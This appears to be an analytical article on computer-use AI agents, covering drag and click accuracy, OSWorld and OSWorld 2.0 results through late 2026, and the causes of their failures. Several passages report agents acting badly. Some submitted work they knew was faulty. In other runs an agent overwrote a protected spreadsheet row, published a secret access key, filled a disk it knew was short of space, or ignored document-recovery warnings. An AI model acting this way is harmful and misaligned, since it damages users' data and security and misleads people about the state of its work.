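| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 76.7% | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 74.8% | 53 |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 28.9% | 201 |

Every model in the table did worse on drags and moves than on clicks. But among the four Claude models, the share of useful drags ranged from 41% to 74% while task completion varied by only two points. The two models with the lowest shares of useful drags took 99 and 109 steps per task, compared with 67 and 76 for the other two.

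This is consistent with agents usually repeating a failed drag until it works. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 41% of the time needs 2.4 attempts on average, and one that succeeds 74% of the time needs about 1.4. The extra steps could also have other causes, since the models differ in many ways.

A step can make no progress even when the agent clicks accurately, because it may have chosen the wrong button. The third column also includes pointer movements that don't drag anything. The judge was less reliable on progress than on most other questions, with an agreement score of 74.7 out of 100 against human labels, compared with 94.1 for a second human. The similar completion rates are therefore better evidence than the exact percentages for drags.

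Basic clicking can still hold an agent back. Wang and colleagues describe MiniMax M3 repeatedly missing the button that closes a window. The model completed 75.2% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, so its clicking can't be this poor everywhere. It may have handled the new benchmark's unfamiliar Linux desktops poorly, or the test software may have interpreted its coordinates in the wrong reference frame.

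### How many OSWorld tasks need a drag?

Bout and colleagues found a drag in successful runs of 50 of 361 OSWorld tasks, or 13.9%.

| Type of software | Tasks with a drag |
|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 18 |
| Word processing | 9 |
| Several applications | 9 |
| Slides | 7 |
| Image editing | 6 |
| Code editing | 1 |

The team says these tasks require a drag, but a successful run with a drag shows only that dragging is one way to do them. In a spreadsheet, for example, an agent can select a range by holding Shift and pressing the arrow keys, or by typing "J2:J10" into a box.

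In one pair of runs, two agents with the same prompt, tools and step limit had to fill a formula down a column. Holo3-35B, H Company's computer-use model, selected the right cells with a drag and completed the task. Qwen3.5-35B, which has the same architecture but isn't specialized for computer use, selected the wrong range and failed. A bad drag can evidently ruin a task, but a single pair of runs doesn't show how often this happens.

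An agent could fail all 50 tasks and still score 86% on OSWorld. Holo3-35B got only 23.2% of the drags right on DragOn, yet completed 80.4% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified. The drags in DragOn are harder than most in ordinary work, and the benchmark allows one attempt.

### Keyboard shortcuts, scripts and better instructions

An agent can often avoid the actions that are hardest in grounding tests. To place the caret between the "g" and the "r" in "agreement" without having to click in an 8-pixel gap, it can search for the word, press the left arrow to move to the start of the match, and press the right arrow twice.

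Spatial instructions may also be less of a problem in a working agent, because the planner sees the screen and can write a better instruction. If the button left of "Cancel" is "Save", the planner can ask for "Save". *CUA-Suite* lists UI-Vision results for the grounder Phi-Ground alone and with o3 as its planner.

| System | Basic | Functional | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-Ground-7B | 36.8% | 37.1% | 7.6% |
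| Phi-Ground-7B with o3 | 44.2% | 43.8% | 20.5% |

Adding a planner nearly tripled spatial accuracy and raised accuracy on the other two types by about a fifth. With the planner, spatial accuracy was still less than half of basic accuracy.

Scripts can replace even more mouse work. Epoch AI reviewed each OSWorld task and found that about 15% need only a terminal, a window where the user types commands. For another 30%, an agent can replace much of the intended mouse work with commands and Python scripts. One such task is to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet range with the value above it, which a short script can do by editing the file directly.

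Agents do use alternatives to clicking. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer benchmark with much longer tasks, clicks made up 27.4% of actions, terminal commands 24.7% and keyboard shortcuts 14.0%. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs. Claude Opus 4.7 spent roughly 37% on those methods and roughly 37% on the graphical interface. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent system built to combine these methods, in which one part can click, type and drag while another runs commands on the same machine.

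Tools for running code may raise scores, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Yutori lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1% on OSWorld-Verified without such tools, and Pointer's agent, which uses the same model, at 81.5% with them. The pattern is less clear for agents based on Claude Opus 4.5, where one without code tools scored 67.1% and three with them scored between 66.0% and 76.3%. These systems also differ in ways other than their access to code. Even without a code tool, an agent can open a terminal on the screen and type into it, and Epoch AI saw some such agents install software for editing spreadsheets.

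Avoiding the interface can cause other errors. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row when it should have added new purchases below. In another, it had to build an animated transition between slides but produced a series of rendered pictures.

### Where agents stand in late 2026

When OSWorld came out in 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified and Claude Opus 5 83.4%, without special code tools. Intelligence Indeed's agent, the best system that used such tools, scored 90.2%.

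The leading agents are therefore well above the human baseline, but that baseline is fairly weak. The human testers were college students who didn't always know the software, and they attempted the original tasks, many of which contained faults that XLANG Lab has since corrected. Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors, so the best agents may be close to the highest score possible without luck.

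OSWorld 2.0, also from XLANG Lab, leaves much more room for improvement. It has 108 tasks, such as preparing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The benchmark reports the share of tasks an agent fully completes and a partial score based on an average of 27 checks per task. The table shows results at a 500-step limit, taken from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page as it stood in early December 2026.

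| Model | Completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |

Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6% was the best result when the benchmark came out in June, so the record more than doubled in under six months. The leaderboard also has a second entry for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with only 31.4% of tasks completed in full and no explanation for the difference.

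Newer models have no directly comparable results. Steel.dev, which collects published scores, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as completing 41.7% of tasks in full, with a partial score of 77.9%, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. It lists a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a subset of tasks that don't need the internet.

Agents now complete most of the work on these long tasks but often leave something wrong or unfinished. The partial scores alone don't show whether a misplaced click or a forgotten requirement caused these failures.

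### Grounding errors and other errors

In 2024, the OSWorld team blamed the low scores mainly on poor grounding and on not knowing how to operate the software. *CUA-Suite* gives more detailed figures for OpenCUA-32B, a specialized model from 2025. The model received a task in professional software, the last five correct actions and a screenshot, and had to give the next action. A person judged 576 of its answers.

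| Judgement | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of action and its settings | 495 of 576 | 85.9% |
| Position, for actions that need one | 195 of 372 | 52.4% |
| Whole step | 332 of 576 | 57.6% |

Of the 244 wrong steps, 81 had the wrong kind of action. In the other 163, or two thirds, the action was right but the position was wrong.

The position errors include some planning errors, so they don't show that grounding is the main problem. The model had to work out which control to use. If it chose the wrong menu but clicked it accurately, the step would count as the right kind of action in the wrong place. In the painting program Krita, for example, the model chose a panel on the far right of the screen when it needed a tool on the far left.

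The distances also suggest that few of the errors were slight misses. In a related automatic test of the same model, 22.0% of clicks and drags were within 20 pixels of the recorded position, 15.7% were between 20 and 50 pixels away, and 62.3% were farther off. A more precise cursor would not have fixed most of these distant actions, though some may have been valid alternatives to the recorded action.

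For stronger models on longer tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that basic control of the interface is not the main problem. It describes five causes of failure:

- **Missed information.** The agent overlooks a requirement, ignores a message that arrives during the task, or guesses when it should ask the user.
- **Poor timing.** The screen changes between the screenshot and the click.
- **Weak domain knowledge.** The agent produces a plausible engineering model with the wrong dimensions, for example.
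- **Too little checking.** It submits a form without confirming that the fields are right.
- **Forgetting.** Details that it found early in the task are gone by the end.

The paper doesn't report what share of failures each cause accounts for, so we can't work out how many better grounding would prevent. The completion rates don't settle this either. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task when limited to one action per step. If 27.4% of those were clicks, the share across all the models, it clicked about 87 times per task. If it missed 2% of its clicks and never recovered from a miss, it would complete at most 17% of tasks, not far above the 13.9% it actually completed. The case against blaming missed clicks rests on the researchers' reading of the runs, in which they saw agents carry out individual actions well but lose track of the whole task.

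Some indirect evidence supports them. The team marked 45 of the 108 tasks as requiring visual-spatial precision, such as exact geometry or layout. GPT-5.5's partial score was 51.2% on these tasks and 49.5% on all tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.9% on them and about 49% overall. If imprecision were the main obstacle, the drops would probably be larger. This evidence is only rough, because an agent can produce exact geometry with code, without using the mouse.

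Static grounding tests can't detect the timing failures. In a travel-booking task, an advertisement moved around the screen while the agent was deciding what to do. The agent correctly located the close button in its screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. Only six of the 108 tasks have an interface that changes continuously like this.

Agents also do little of the recovery that would make small errors harmless. Recovering from errors and repairing earlier work together made up less than 7% of each model's activity. The low completion rates make it unlikely that there was simply little to repair. In several runs, an agent noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

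### Work that still needs precise pointing

Precise pointing matters most when an agent can't replace it with keys or code. Bout and colleagues note that many programs and websites offer no direct connection for other software, which leaves the graphical interface as the only way to control them. An agent can still use keyboard shortcuts in many of them, but shortcuts are less useful for drawing a curve, outlining part of a photo or placing a marker on a map.

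Creative software was also among the hardest for OpenCUA-32B. *CUA-Suite* reports that the share of its clicks and drags within 50 pixels of the recorded position ranged from 3.6% to 73.3% across applications. The share was at the low end for creative tools and for programs built around a canvas, a blank area where the user draws or arranges objects. It was higher for programs that resemble web pages. A canvas often has no labels near where the agent has to act, so text matching helps little.

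Agents sometimes fail at design work for reasons that better pointing would not fix. In OSWorld 2.0's engineering task, agents had to rebuild a support bracket from a drawing, and they failed because they lost track of which dimension belonged to which part. In a video-editing task, they worked from a few still frames and simple commands, and lost the structure and timing of the edit. Better pointing might help more with small manual adjustments, such as trimming a clip on a timeline or nudging a text box to the left.

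The harmful side effects that *OSWorld 2.0* describes came from agents paying too little attention to the consequences of actions they intended, not from misplaced clicks. One agent published a secret access key along with a software project. Another filled the disk with audio files although it had noticed that space was short. A third repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.
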